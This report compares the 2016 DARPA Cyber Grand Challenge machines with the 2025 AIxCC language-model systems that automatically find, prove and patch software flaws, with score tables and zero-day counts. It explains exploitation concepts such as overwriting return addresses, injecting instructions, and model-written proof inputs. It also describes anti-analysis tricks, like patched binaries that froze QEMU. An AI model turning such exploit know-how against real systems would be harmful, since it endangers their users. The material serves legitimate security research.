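Symbolic execution follows one of the failed messages to the comparison, solves 3*n* + 7 = 1,000,000,000 for *n*, the first four bytes, and gets 333,333,331. The fuzzer can then start from a message that passes the check, and will soon produce a name that is too long.

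Symbolic execution is too slow to explore a whole program by itself. Every yes-or-no decision in a program can double the number of possible paths, so 30 decisions in a row can produce more than a billion paths. Driller, the crash-finding tool in Mechanical Phish, avoided most of them by following only the paths taken by inputs that AFL had kept. Along each path, it looked for branches that no input had taken yet, solved for an input that would take them, and passed that input to AFL.

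Mayhem began with symbolic execution and added fuzzing. It grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, by Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, described a system that found flaws in compiled programs and wrote a working exploit for each. According to ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software*, the team then spent two years preparing for the contest and put much of that effort into the symbolic executor. Brumley reports that fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution only 33%. These figures understate the value of symbolic execution because they count only the technique that finally exposed each bug. Often the symbolic executor had first reached a promising part of the program and passed it to the fuzzer.

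The machines could also get inputs from recorded traffic. The referee's legitimate requests were good starting points for fuzzing because they used many features of each service. However, there were thousands of recordings per service, and most were repetitive. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge* describes how Xandra used an extra copy of AFL to discard any recording that did not reach new code.

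Some services also gave each user a random login code to send back. Replaying a recorded session sent the old code, so the service rejected the login and the fuzzer never reached the features after it. Xandra looked for text that appeared in both the recorded replies and the user's recorded messages but not in the service's new replies. Such text was probably an old login code, so Xandra tried replacing it with pieces of the new reply and kept any version that got further into the program.

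Mechanical Phish switched off the randomness while fuzzing. It handled the codes later by writing proofs that read the service's random number during the attack and calculated the right response. It was also supposed to learn from recorded traffic, but a scheduling bug made it download all the recordings every minute, and it analysed traffic only for the first 15 rounds.

### Turning the crash into a proof

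In the simplest layout, the mail server stores its return address directly after the 64-byte space, so bytes 65 to 68 of the name overwrite it. To turn the crash into a proof, a machine only had to work out which bytes of the message controlled the processor when the program crashed, without needing to understand the programmer's mistake.

Mechanical Phish had two tools for this. One changed a single byte at a time and checked whether the crash address changed. It was fast, but it failed when the program did anything complicated with the bytes, such as multiplying them. The other tool, Rex, traced the crash symbolically and built a formula for the contents of each register and memory location. It then tried a list of known attack methods. For the mail server, it could put its own machine instructions in the first 64 bytes of the name and set the return address to point to them. The proof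 received the values agreed with the referee only during the attack, so Mechanical Phish included a small solver in its proofs to calculate the final message then.

Some leaks do not cause a crash. If the mail server repeated the sender's name along with some neighbouring memory, it would keep running. Mechanical Phish's third tool, Colorguard, treated only the secret flag page as unknown and checked whether an attacker could calculate any four of its bytes from the program's output, so it could detect a leak even if the program had scrambled the bytes first.

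This approach could exploit only flaws that suited a method on the list. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018), a paper by the machine's builders, explains that a human attacker often prepares a program's memory before triggering a flaw, for instance by storing a message in the right place. Mechanical Phish could not go back and do this, so it relied on the fuzzer having done it by chance.

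### Rewriting the compiled program

A length check takes one line to add in source code, but inserting instructions into a compiled program moves everything after them, while existing jumps still lead to the old addresses. The simplest solution is a *detour*, which replaces an existing instruction with a jump to new code at the end of the program. The new code checks the length, performs the replaced instruction and jumps back. Detours are fairly reliable, but the extra jumps slow the program down.

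Mechanical Phish's preferred method was *reassembly*, which converts the whole program back into editable instructions, replaces its addresses with labels, and rebuilds it after the changes. The resulting program runs faster, but the machine has to guess which numbers are addresses and which are ordinary data, and a wrong guess can break the program. Reassembly worked nearly every time in the contest because the services were small, but Mechanical Phish's builders did not expect it to work well on large, complex software.

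Reassembly also let Mechanical Phish speed up the services, most of which the organisers had compiled without the usual optimisations. The gains helped offset the overhead of its defences, and its patched programs often ran as fast as the originals.

These defences left individual flaws unrepaired. One of them scrambled each return address with a random number when a function started and unscrambled it when the function ended. If an overlong name overwrote the mail server's return address, unscrambling would make the attacker's value unpredictable. The server would still crash, but not at the agreed address, so the proof would fail. On a real mail server, the attacker could still knock the service offline. Team Shellphish had planned to add targeted repairs but lacked the people to finish them, and feared the penalty for replacing a service repeatedly.

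Mayhem and Xandra combined general defences with targeted patches. When Mayhem found a flaw, it added safety checks to the code around the crash. It also wrote its own tests for each service, ran several candidate patches through them and chose the best. *A League of Extraordinary Machines* (Davidson, 2017) describes one of Xandra's general defences. Xandra put a one-byte marker at every location where a function could properly return, and the program stopped if a function returned to a location without the marker. This kept attackers from redirecting a return to their own instructions, unless those instructions began with the same byte, but attackers could still redirect it to the wrong marked location.

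Teams also tried to prevent rivals from studying their patches. Mechanical Phish's patched programs contained a calculation that froze QEMU, a common tool for running programs in a simulated computer. During the final it also froze the organisers' display, which relied on QEMU. Team Shellphish expected similar traps from others, so it ran its heavier analyses only on the original services, and it knew of no team that did otherwise. Davidson's diagram of Xandra, however, shows rivals' patched programs among the inputs to its analysis. Still, if most machines avoided analysing rivals' patched programs, that would help explain why Price and colleagues found no team exploiting a flaw introduced by a rival's patch.

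### Deciding when to patch

Because a team lost a round of points when it replaced a service, Mayhem fielded patches only when an attack seemed likely. Team members explained in ForAllSecure's podcast that if Mayhem found a flaw within seconds of receiving a service, it treated the flaw as one that rivals would also find. When Mayhem had a crash but no working proof, it sent rivals the crashing input to provoke them into taking their services offline for unnecessary patches. By Team Shellphish's count, Mayhem patched only ten programs in the whole game.

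Mechanical Phish tried to patch every service once. If it had a proof ready in a service's second round, it delayed the patch by a round so the proof could run first. If a patched service then performed badly, the machine restored the original and never patched that service again. Its builders settled on this strategy only a few hours before the final. They assumed rivals would break about 70% of the services, because machines had crashed about that share in the qualifier. At that rate, patching in advance would have been worthwhile. But a crash alone no longer counted in the final, and rivals broke only 24% of the services.

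| | Mayhem | Xandra | Mechanical Phish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding crashes | Fuzzing combined with a symbolic executor developed over several years | AFL and a symbolic engine called Grace, with about 80% of computing power spent on attack | AFL, with symbolic execution only along the inputs it kept |
| Defences | General defences and targeted patches, chosen by testing | General defences and targeted patches | General defences only |
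| When it patched | When an attack seemed likely | Chosen by a central decision program from the state of the game | Once for nearly every service |

### The final scores

The seven machines proved flaws in 20 of the 82 challenge sets. The other 62 also contained provable flaws, but no machine managed to use one against a rival.

| Machine | Final score | Challenge sets it broke | Successful attacks | Its own sets that rivals broke | Rank in defence / attack / availability |
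|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 11 | 187 | 16 | 6 / 6 / 1 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 4 | 214 | 14 | 1 / 4 / 2 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 15 | 402 | 12 | 2 / 1 / 5 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 6 | 265 | 15 | 3 / 3 / 4 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 9 | 392 | 16 | 4 / 2 / 6 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 2 | 22 | 18 | 7 / 7 / 3 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 6 | 210 | 17 | 5 / 5 / 7 |

The attack figures come from Team Shellphish and the rankings from Davidson. An attack counts once for each rival it succeeds against in each round, so a machine could earn many successes from a few proofs of vulnerability. Xandra broke only four challenge sets but averaged more than 50 successes on each. GrammaTech attributes this to Xandra finding its proofs early.

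Mayhem's low rank in attack is misleading. It had broken ten challenge sets by round 49, while Mechanical Phish had broken six. Mayhem stalled soon afterwards, probably because it could no longer process incoming data fast enough, and broke only one more set in the rest of the game. The total of 20 might have been higher if Mayhem had not stalled.

The machines also found more flaws than the 20 successes indicate. Mechanical Phish found crashes it judged exploitable in more than 40 programs but produced proofs for only 15 challenge sets. One cause was a misplaced line in its code that made it skip every challenge set made up of several programs. Team Shellphish blames the rest on scheduling problems it never identified.

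Mechanical Phish's patches also did worse in the final than in testing, where fewer than 2% had broken a program or slowed it too much. In the final, the system produced patches for 78 challenge sets and had to withdraw 17 of them, ten because the service no longer worked and seven because it was too slow.

Measurement errors may have affected the order below first place. In the first round of each service, before anyone could patch it, all seven teams ran the same program and should have had the same availability score. Their averages instead ranged from 0.982 for Mechanical Phish to 0.999 for Jima. Team Shellphish calculates that if the luckiest and unluckiest teams had swapped luck, their relative scores could have changed by about 3.2%, slightly more than the gap between second and third place. Shellphish had an interest in this conclusion, and the calculation assumes that the difference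 in luck lasted the whole game. Still, most of the gaps further down the table were under 2%, so the exact order is weak evidence about which machine was better.

### The score of a machine that did nothing

An inactive machine would have left the original programs running and attacked nobody. Its score can be estimated from the files DARPA published for each round, which list the active challenge sets and the result of every proof. The estimate gives the inactive machine 200 points per round for each active challenge set, or 100 if any machine's proof succeeded against any rival's copy of that set. This assumes the proof would also have worked on an unpatched copy.

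Adding up the active sets over all 96 rounds gives 1,422, and at least one proof succeeded in 259 of those cases. The inactive machine's total is therefore:

(1,422 × 200) − (259 × 100) = 258,500

The inactive machine would have placed third, behind Xandra and ahead of Mechanical Phish. The maximum possible score was 568,800, with 400 points in each case. Mayhem won with 47% of that maximum, and the inactive machine would have had 45%.

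The estimate has two acknowledged weaknesses. It relies on the published results of each round without auditing them. It may also miss some attacks, because a proof that failed against six patched rivals might have succeeded against an unpatched machine. Either weakness could affect the ranking, since the inactive machine finishes only about 4,000 points ahead of Mechanical Phish.

Mayhem's breakdown partly confirms the estimate, because in each of the 24 rounds from 71 to 94 Mayhem scored exactly what the estimate gives an inactive machine. The estimate is therefore accurate for at least a quarter of the game. The match also shows that an unpatched service could earn full availability points, as the estimate assumes. If the inactive machine's availability had instead equaled Mechanical Phish's average of 0.982 throughout, it would have scored about 254,000 and finished just behind Mechanical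 Phish.

Team Shellphish's own estimate was harsher. It assumed that once a proof had worked against any team, the inactive machine was broken in every later round in which that challenge set was active. The inactive machine would still have scored 255,678 points, enough for third place. Both estimates leave the other machines' scores unchanged, although those machines would have gained some extra points because a rival that never patched is easier to attack.

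The same method shows how many points Mechanical Phish lost through its patching strategy. Without any patches, it would have scored 267,065 and finished second. If it had patched each service only after launching its own attack on it, it would have scored 271,506 and won by 1,464 points. These calculations rely on hindsight, and the other teams could have improved their scores in the same way.

When Mechanical Phish patched a service in round 39, the measured performance of all its other patched services dropped, and it responded by withdrawing every patch. Over the next three rounds it scored 3,808 points, while an inactive machine would have scored 8,700. The 4,892-point difference is larger than its final deficit to the inactive machine under either estimate.

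### Was it a proof of principle?

On the day of the final, DARPA quoted Walker as saying the contest had given "clear proof of principle" that fast, scalable machine defence was possible. Walker compared it to the Wright brothers' first flight, which did not go very far. His claim is consistent with the strong score of an inactive machine. That score shows that the machines often defended the wrong services, but they could still have defended the right ones well.

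Davidson's figures appear to compare each machine's defence with leaving its services alone, first for services that no rival broke and then for services that at least one rival broke.

| Machine | Points from defending services nobody broke | Points from defending services somebody broke | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | −477 | +8,849 | +8,372 |
| Xandra | −13,441 | +15,071 | +1,630 |
| Mechanical Phish | −25,308 | +13,162 | −12,146 |
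| Rubeus | −10,901 | +473 | −10,429 |
| Galactica | −25,385 | +8,188 | −17,197 |
| Jima | −10,903 | +244 | −10,659 |
| Crspy | −27,971 | +3,280 | −24,690 |

All seven machines gained points by defending services that were under threat, and Xandra gained the most. Davidson counts only one case, in one round, in which a rival got past Xandra's defences. But five of the seven machines lost more points than they gained this way, because they also patched services that nobody broke. Xandra lost over 13,000 points on such patches, which casts doubt on Team Shellphish's guess that it patched only when it detected an attack. Mayhem's main advantage in defence was leaving most services unpatched.

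The organisers rebuilt several historically important flaws in invented services, including the one behind SQL Slammer, a worm that spread across the internet in 2003, and a notoriously difficult one in the mail program Sendmail. Shellphish (2016) reported proofs of both that worked every time. According to Davidson, machines found and patched versions of these two flaws and of Heartbleed in under five minutes. According to a press release in Electronic Specifier, *GrammaTech places second in DARPA’s Cyber Grand Challenge*, Xandra also exposed a flaw that DARPA had not known about.

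These results support Walker's claim that a machine can find, prove and patch a flaw very quickly without help. They give much less support to the claim that such defence can scale, because rivals failed to break three quarters of the services even though each contained a provable flaw, and the software was far smaller and simpler than most real programs.

### Mayhem against human teams

DEF CON's organisers ran their 2016 capture-the-flag game in the same format as the machine contest so that the winning machine, Mayhem, could enter. It played against 14 human teams over three days and finished last with 72,047 points. Brumley, who also mentored the winning human team, PPP, points out that Mayhem was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days.

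| Place | Team | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PPP | 113,555 |
| 2 | b1o0p | 98,891 |
| 3 | DEFKOR | 97,468 |
| 10 | Shellphish | 78,044 |
| 13 | !SpamAndHex | 73,993 |
| 15 | Mayhem | 72,047 |

Mayhem finished 1,321 points behind the team in 14th place. That small gap may not mean much, because even a weak team would have had a respectable score if the DEF CON game also gave points for unattacked services. PPP's winning score, 58% higher than Mayhem's, is a more informative comparison. Davidson, whose machine had just finished second to Mayhem, concluded that human teams could easily beat such systems.

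It is unclear whether a technical problem held Mayhem back. Brumley's account mentions none, but Shellphish, which connected Mechanical Phish to the same game to help its human players, called the incompatibilities between the two contests' interfaces "brutal". Mayhem may have had similar trouble, in which case its score would understate its ability to find flaws.

Brumley attributes the result to the different strengths of people and Mayhem. People were better at deciding where to look and could invent new kinds of attack, while Mayhem could only look for the kinds its programmers had given it. But Mayhem was better at keeping track of exact details. Human players once suspected that a line of code was vulnerable but could not work out how to exploit it, because the attack depended on a complicated combination of earlier decisions in the program. Mayhem calculated a working exploit in a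 fraction of a second.

Shellphish's experience also suggests that humans and machines complemented each other. Mechanical Phish recorded how its human teammates used each service and started its fuzzing from their inputs, which helped it get deep into programs where it would otherwise have got stuck. The machine assisted with five exploits. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that, by building on the human inputs, it found more than half of the vulnerabilities that the combined team identified.

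## How the language-model systems of 2025 worked

All seven AIxCC finalists ran fuzzers, as the machines of 2016 had done, and combined them with language models. In six systems, a model wrote inputs for the fuzzers. In five, a model searched the code for flaws and wrote proofs itself. The systems did much of this work with *agents*, which are programs that let a model repeatedly choose a tool, such as a code search or a debugger, read the result and pick the next step. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the time limits as six hours for a delta scan and twelve for a full scan.

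### Fuzzing with a model's help

A fuzzer starts from sample inputs, called *seeds*, and alters them. It gets further into a program if the seeds already look like normal input. Five teams therefore collected seeds from public sources before the contest and matched them to harnesses, for example by giving PDF files to a harness that reads PDFs.

The models wrote more seeds at two points. At the start, a model read the harness to work out what kind of input it took. Later, when the fuzzer stopped making progress, a model looked at the code that no input had reached and tried to write an input that would reach it. Theori (2025) reports that this often worked even when the fuzzer had started from a good collection of seeds.

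The models usually wrote a short Python script that generated the input, instead of writing the input directly. Suppose every message to the imaginary mail server must begin with its length and end with a checksum. A model can easily miscount the bytes, but a script calculates both numbers correctly. A script can also use existing software. For example, Theori's system built zip archives with Python's zip library.

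Shellphish's "Grammar Guy" used a model to write a grammar, a set of rules for valid input, and to revise it based on which code the fuzzer had not reached. Team Atlanta also used models to write grammars, as well as programs that altered existing inputs in ways suited to the target.

Symbolic execution, which had been central in 2016, played a much smaller part. Zhang and colleagues found it only in Team Atlanta's system, which used a modified version of an existing tool for C and a new engine for Java. Team Atlanta had hoped to use existing tools unmodified but found that the tools did not scale to software of this size.

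### From a code change to a proof

Suppose a proposed change to the mail server adds the command for restoring old messages, which lacks a length check. In a delta scan, a model reads the change and reports a suspected flaw. Theori's agent had to give the function, the mistake and the conditions for triggering it. According to Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025), Theori required the conditions mainly to make the model consider whether a harness could reach the flaw, which reduced false alarms.

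A full scan produces many suspected bugs. Theori's system collected them from models and from Infer, a static code checker. About 99.9% of Infer's warnings were false, so the system filtered the suspects in two stages. First, a model classified each suspect as "likely" or "unlikely", and the system scored the suspect using the probability the model gave each word. This cost about $0.001 per suspect. An agent then examined the top 20% at about $0.50 each. For 10,000 suspects, the two stages would cost about $1,010, compared with $5,000 for sending every suspect to the agent.

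Next, the system has to find a harness that reaches the new command and work out what a valid message looks like. Theori's system wrote an *input encoder*, a Python function that turned meaningful parts, such as the command and the sender's name, into the bytes the harness expected. It tested the encoder separately and reused it for other suspected bugs behind the same harness.

The first message with a long name may still fail, perhaps because the server rejects messages without a date. The system then shows the model which code ran, and the model tries again. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, Fuzzing Brain, that gave a model five attempts by default before switching to the next of five models. It also describes a more advanced version that wrote five inputs per attempt and tried up to 20 routes from the harness to the changed code. Theori's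 system ran three models in parallel and stopped the other two when one succeeded.

An input that fails to trigger a flaw can still give a fuzzer a useful starting point. If a message reaches the faulty code with a 60-byte name, nothing crashes, but a fuzzer that starts from this message may soon make the name longer. Five systems passed such inputs to their fuzzers, and in Theori's system the fuzzer sometimes triggered the flaw before the model did. The systems of Team Atlanta, Theori and Shellphish also passed information from the fuzzers to the models, including inputs that had reached a suspected flaw without triggering it.

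Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) follows a real flaw through most of these steps. In a rehearsal, Infer flagged a possible arithmetic overflow in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program. The agent's input failed early because it lacked an identifier the protocol requires, and a second agent used a debugger to identify what was missing. The system produced a proof after about 40 minutes and $4.25 of model use. Theori's fuzzers never found the flaw, despite running for many hours on many processors. However, Theori chose this example from a much larger set of records, and its system rarely triggered the flaw in other test runs.

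### Writing and testing a patch

The patching systems all followed a similar loop. They looked for the cause of a crash, wrote a patch, tested it and used the result to improve the next attempt. They then removed duplicates and submitted the rest.

A program can crash far from the code that caused the crash. For example, the mail server might record a wrong length when a message arrives but crash only when someone opens the message an hour later. Four systems therefore had a separate agent or component for finding the cause, and three of these compared several proofs of the same flaw.

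The standard patch format depends on line numbers, which models often get wrong. Fuzzing Brain's system had the model rewrite the whole function, then used Git, a version-control program, to compute the difference. Theori's system accepted slightly inaccurate patches and searched for the best-matching place in the code.

To test a patch, the systems rebuilt the project, replayed one or more proofs and usually ran the project's own tests. They sent any error message back to the model. Rebuilding was slow, and Team Atlanta needed more than ten minutes to check a patch for Nginx. *PatchIsland*, which describes the team's patching system, reports that reusing earlier build results cut build times by 55% for C projects and by 66% for the Java projects where reuse was possible. To save time, Fuzzing Brain ran 20 to 30 patching processes at once on a single computer.

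Once a patch passed, Team Atlanta's system replayed the waiting crashes against it and dropped those the patch had fixed. A later patch replaced an earlier one if it also covered everything the earlier one did. This saves a maintainer from reading two repairs of one flaw, but it can favour a large patch that mixes several repairs.

### Patching a flaw without a proof

Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse took the risk of submitting patches for flaws they had not proved, because a patch could earn up to three times as many points as a proof.

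If half the time had passed without a proof of the flaw, Fuzzing Brain's system tried to write a patch anyway. In a delta scan, it gave the model every function that the change had modified. In a full scan, a model first scored each function that a harness could reach on a scale of 1 to 10, and the system kept up to five that scored at least 7. After writing a patch, the system ran a fuzzer on the patched program for 60 seconds and rejected the patch if anything new crashed. (Zhang and colleagues, who studied the submitted code, give 25 seconds.) This test was weak because the system had already spent hours trying and failing to trigger the flaw in the original program.

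Theori's system began writing a patch while it was still working on the proof. For one flaw in SQLite, the finished proof showed that the early patch was incomplete, so the system tried again. For another, the early patch worked. Trail of Bits, relying on interviews from before the code was public, reported that Theori allowed up to two unproven patches for each proven one.

Team Atlanta's system could also patch without proofs, but the team turned this feature off after long debate and internal tests. The team credits Theori with three correct patches of this kind in the final. These could have earned at most 18 points before any bundle bonus, while the accuracy multiplier reduced Theori's score by 16.3 points overall. This comparison probably understates the value of patching without proofs. Zhang and colleagues tentatively attribute Theori's bursts of bad submissions to poor removal of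 duplicates, and a system that submitted only a few unproven patches could have gained points from them.

A missing parameter in one function call also contributed to Fuzzing Brain's many wrong patches. It crashed the system's patching processes without warning, and the system submitted many patches without testing them against the known proofs.

### Seven designs

| Team and system | Main idea | Finding flaws | Writing patches |
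|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta (Atlantis) | Combine independent methods | Three separate systems that used fuzzing and models | Eight agents, stopping when one produced a valid patch |
| Trail of Bits (Buttercup) | Use a fixed workflow, with models only where ordinary tools fall short | Standard fuzzers and model-written inputs | Four agents with separate jobs |
| Theori (RoboDuck) | Let models do most of the work | Models that judged suspects and wrote proofs, with fuzzing as a backup | One main agent that could ask another about the code |
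| Fuzzing Brain (FuzzingBrain) | Keep the structure simple and try many strategies | 10 model strategies and basic fuzzing | 13 model strategies |
| Shellphish (Artiphishell) | Cover as many techniques as possible, with 53 components | Fuzzing with grammars, static checkers and models | An agent and a simpler one-step patcher, with all candidates ranked |
| 42-b3yond-6ug (BugBuster) | Prefer simple, stable tools | Mainly fuzzing, with models supplying seeds | One agent in 16 configurations |
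| Lacrosse (Lacrosse) | Add models to a much older system | Hundreds of fuzzing processes | One workflow that moved from cheaper to more expensive models |

Theori's team included people who had worked on Mayhem, the 2016 winner, but it chose to rely on models first. It expected a system built this way to improve without extra work as the models improved. Theori also wrote that no other team had models write proofs directly, but Zhang and colleagues found agents that did this in five systems.

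Theori let its agents plan freely but restricted their tools. An agent with an ordinary command line might search the Linux source code for "main" and receive nine megabytes of text, far more than the model can take in. Theori's search tool instead returned an error with an instruction to narrow the search. Separate agents answered questions about the code or ran the debugger, and the main agent received only their answers.

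Trail of Bits went further in limiting what models had to do. It used separate agents for different parts of patching (Trail of Bits, 2025), which Zhang and colleagues list as finding the cause, choosing a strategy, writing the patch and analysing failures. The team believed mid-tier models were good enough once it had divided the problem well, so it avoided the most expensive reasoning models. Its fuzzers were standard too. They moved between harnesses in short sessions, according to the team's *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*.

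Second place suggests this approach was at least competitive. Kim and colleagues at Team Atlanta, who built Atlantis, think their use of more powerful models may have contributed to its stronger result. But the team has also written that a small model, GPT-4o-mini, often did better than larger ones on its tasks. Neither observation separates the effect of the model from that of the rest of the system.

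Team Atlanta's main belief was that different methods fail on different problems. It pointed out that combining them works only with a reliable way to pick out the good results, such as checking that a proof of a flaw causes a crash, or replaying that proof against a patch. In a laboratory test on 92 flaws, the team ran five of its patching agents five times each. The two best agents each produced passing patches for 84 flaws, and all five together covered 87. Combining agents more clearly improved reliability. One agent depended on code-navigation software that sometimes failed, and the others could continue when it did.

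The same team's results offer some evidence about how far to trust models to find flaws. Of its three bug-finding systems, the one for both languages relied most on models and needed the fewest changes to how a project was built. It produced 84 of the 118 proofs listed as verified in the surviving logs. But it also had the largest share of the model budget, and 68 proofs from the C system are marked as duplicates, so the C system may have found many of the same flaws slightly later.

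Language models helped write more than 90% of Fuzzing Brain's code. This sped up development, but debugging was harder because the team did not know the code well. In rehearsals, the system's model-based strategies found nearly all of its proofs, and fuzzing found only one or two. Sheng and colleagues nevertheless concluded that a wider range of fuzzers would probably have found more. To save money, the team had also turned off the sanitizer for arithmetic errors, so the system could not have proved the planted overflow in dav1d. The system submitted nothing after the fourth day. Zhang and colleagues do not mention this failure, and its cause is unknown because the logs were lost.

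42-b3yond-6ug took nearly the opposite view of models, yet its fuzzing-centred system earned 70.1 points for proofs, second to Team Atlanta's 79.6. Failures during the round held back both Shellphish's system and Lacrosse's, whose design dated back almost ten years, so less can be said about how well either design worked.

### What the models added to fuzzing

Zhang and colleagues estimated what fuzzing could do alone by running ordinary parallel fuzzing in the laboratory on each planted flaw and comparing the results with those from the contest.

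| | Planted flaws | Found by plain fuzzing | Found only by the competing systems | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that plain fuzzing had missed. The gain was largest in Java, where inputs often must follow complicated formats, the standard seeds are poorer, and several flaws make a program run too long instead of crashing.

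Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this gain to language models. Their best evidence is that Trail of Bits, Theori and Fuzzing Brain each found several of these flaws with systems that added little besides models to basic fuzzing. The evidence is indirect, because nobody ran the same systems without the models. Some teams also had private collections of seeds, which could have helped their fuzzers.

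Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in delta scans, in which the change indicates roughly where to look. A fuzzer can also use this information through *directed fuzzing*, which favours inputs that come closer to a chosen piece of code. Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug both did this, but neither found a delta-scan flaw that all the systems without directed fuzzing had missed. This suggests that the models' ability to interpret the change mattered more than knowing its location.

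The models were useful against three kinds of obstacle, one of which was the input's format. Triggering a flaw in PDFBox required a PDF containing a particular kind of form, and triggering one in POI required a valid spreadsheet. Random changes almost always break such files, but a model can work out the format from the code that reads it and write a script that produces files in that format.

Encodings caused a similar difficulty. If the mail server accepts only compressed messages, changing one byte of a compressed message usually leaves the server unable to unpack it. A script can avoid this by writing the long name before compressing the message. The systems handled compression in PDFBox, as well as web-address encoding and alternative forms of Unicode characters in other projects.

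The third kind was a logical condition, such as text that must match a pattern or a number that must satisfy an equation. A language model can read and solve such an equation, which required symbolic execution in 2016. The systems got past mathematical conditions in Commons Compress and in Tika, a Java tool that extracts text from files. They also followed indirect calls in curl, where the program chooses which function to call as it runs.

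### Flaws that defeated the systems

The two C flaws that nobody found were both in curl, and reaching them required several cryptographic steps. One required a series of bit operations, and the other required combining the AES cipher with a text encoding. A model may understand each step, but a mistake in any of them ruins the final input. Zhang and colleagues suggest having a tool check the intermediate results.

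Systems did not always repair the flaws they found. In POI, they wrote text that triggered a flaw in a *regular expression*, a pattern for matching text. Certain inputs made the program try so many ways of matching the pattern that it effectively stopped. To repair the flaw, a system had to work out which inputs were slowest and change the pattern without changing what it accepted. No system did so, although specialised tools for analysing such patterns exist.

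Every finalist left the same seven Java flaws unpatched, as did the two agents that Zhang and colleagues tested afterwards. Four of the flaws were infinite loops. The patching systems relied heavily on crash reports, which contain little information about flaws of this kind.

Team Atlanta's system partly solved this problem by rerunning the stuck Java program and recording its function calls 30 times, since functions that keep reappearing are probably part of the loop. In the team's laboratory test, the system produced passing patches for eight of the nine PDFBox flaws, but the test used only automatic checks, which would not have caught patches that merely cut the loops short.

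### Judging SARIF reports

Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits relied on their own proofs to judge the 13 SARIF reports. Theori relied on its list of suspected vulnerabilities, many of which it had not proved. Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug asked a model for a verdict, and 42-b3yond-6ug used proofs only when the model was unsure. Fuzzing Brain first looked for a matching proof and, if it found none, had three models vote, but its system never marked a report incorrect.

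Systems that waited for proofs left many reports unanswered. Trail of Bits judged only one report and got it right. Team Atlanta judged eight and got two wrong, because its system matched invalid reports to unrelated proofs. This can happen when a real crash passes through code that an invalid report also mentions. Fuzzing Brain judged seven, and Zhang and colleagues give its accuracy as 100% in one place and 87.5% in another.

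The teams that trusted a model judged more reports and earned more points. 42-b3yond-6ug was right about 10 of the 13 reports and earned 9.7 points, the most of any team, while Shellphish was right about nine and earned 8.5. Team Atlanta earned 6.0. But a system that called every report valid would have been right about eight, so the models' verdicts were only slightly better than no analysis, and 13 reports are too few to show a real difference.

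The contest also had an unusually high share of valid reports. In Theori's experience with Infer, only about one warning in 1,000 was real. At that rate, a model that wrongly accepted 23% of false warnings, which was 42-b3yond-6ug's overall error rate, would leave a maintainer about 230 false warnings to check for each real flaw.

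## What the 2025 final found and what it cost

### Planted flaws found and patched

The seven systems in the AIxCC final together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%). At the results ceremony, AIxCC's programme manager, Andrew Carney, gave the number planted as 70 (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*), which made the rates 77% and 61%. DARPA later recounted and corrected its announcement, but the numbers found and patched stayed the same. The old total still appears in DARPA's September podcast episode, *AIxCC* (2025), and in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*.

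Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* attributes a third pair of rates to Carney, 59% found and 43% patched. This is probably a mix-up, since 59 flaws were planted in the semifinal and 43 were patched in the final.

DARPA's corrected announcement is also unclear about the 68% patch rate. It says the teams patched 68% of the vulnerabilities "identified", but the 43 they patched are 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 they found.

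The announcement also says that the systems analysed 54 million lines of code. That figure must count much of the code several times, because seven of the scored challenges used versions of Wireshark, which has 4.9 million lines. Counting each of the 24 scored repositories once gives about 9.6 million lines, based on the sizes Zhang and colleagues list.

The 54 finds are the combined total of all seven systems, and no single system found that many. Team Atlanta had 43 correct proofs, which may include some for zero-days, and Trail of Bits had 28. The right baseline is ordinary fuzzing, which found 34 of the 63 flaws in the laboratory. If the laboratory results and DARPA's total cover the same flaws, fuzzing found two that all seven systems missed.

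Some of the planted flaws were easy to spot. *AIxCC curl details* (2025), a post by curl's lead developer on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, describes the ones in curl. In one, curl copied a header of any length into a 64-byte space, much like the imaginary mail server. Three others were crude null-pointer errors, in which a program tries to use memory address zero. They were in made-up protocols, one called "totallyfineprotocl". The developer considers all the curl flaws straightforward and suspects that many current tools could find them.

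Yet two of those three null-pointer errors appear to be the ones that sit behind cryptographic steps and that no system triggered. Someone reading the code can see such an error at once, but the contest required an input that reached it.

### How many zero-days?

DARPA announced that the systems had also found 18 zero-days, six in C and 12 in Java, and written 11 patches, all for the Java flaws. The systems wrote three of those patches without a proof. The maintainers of systemd had independently found and patched one of the six C flaws.

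Zhang and colleagues count 25 zero-days in ten projects, 12 of them patched. They list ten in C and 15 in Java, both more than DARPA reported, and don't explain the difference. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, gives a third total of 27 candidate flaws, all of which outside engineers reproduced.

The counts probably differ partly because flaws were grouped differently. The list of 25 includes three arithmetic overflows in shadowsocks-libev and at least four stack overflows in PDFBox, and the organisers had no prepared patches to show whether each was a separate flaw. DARPA also announced its count at the ceremony, before the outside engineers had finished checking.

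The number of serious vulnerabilities is smaller than any of these totals. At least ten of the 15 Java flaws exhaust memory or stack space, which can stop a service but does not let an attacker take it over. Four are in POI, whose maintainers tell users to expect any kind of exception when the library processes a document, so they do not treat exceptions as security flaws. The C list is more worrying because it includes a heap overflow in curl and a stack overflow in Wireshark, though it also includes a memory leak and four arithmetic overflows. Still, every finalist found at least one zero-day without human guidance, which is a notable result.

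### The scores

The score components in this table come from Carney's slides, before accuracy penalties. Zhang and colleagues give the components after penalties, so their values are slightly lower.

| Team | Proofs | Patches | SARIF verdicts | Bundles | Total before penalties | Penalty | Final score |
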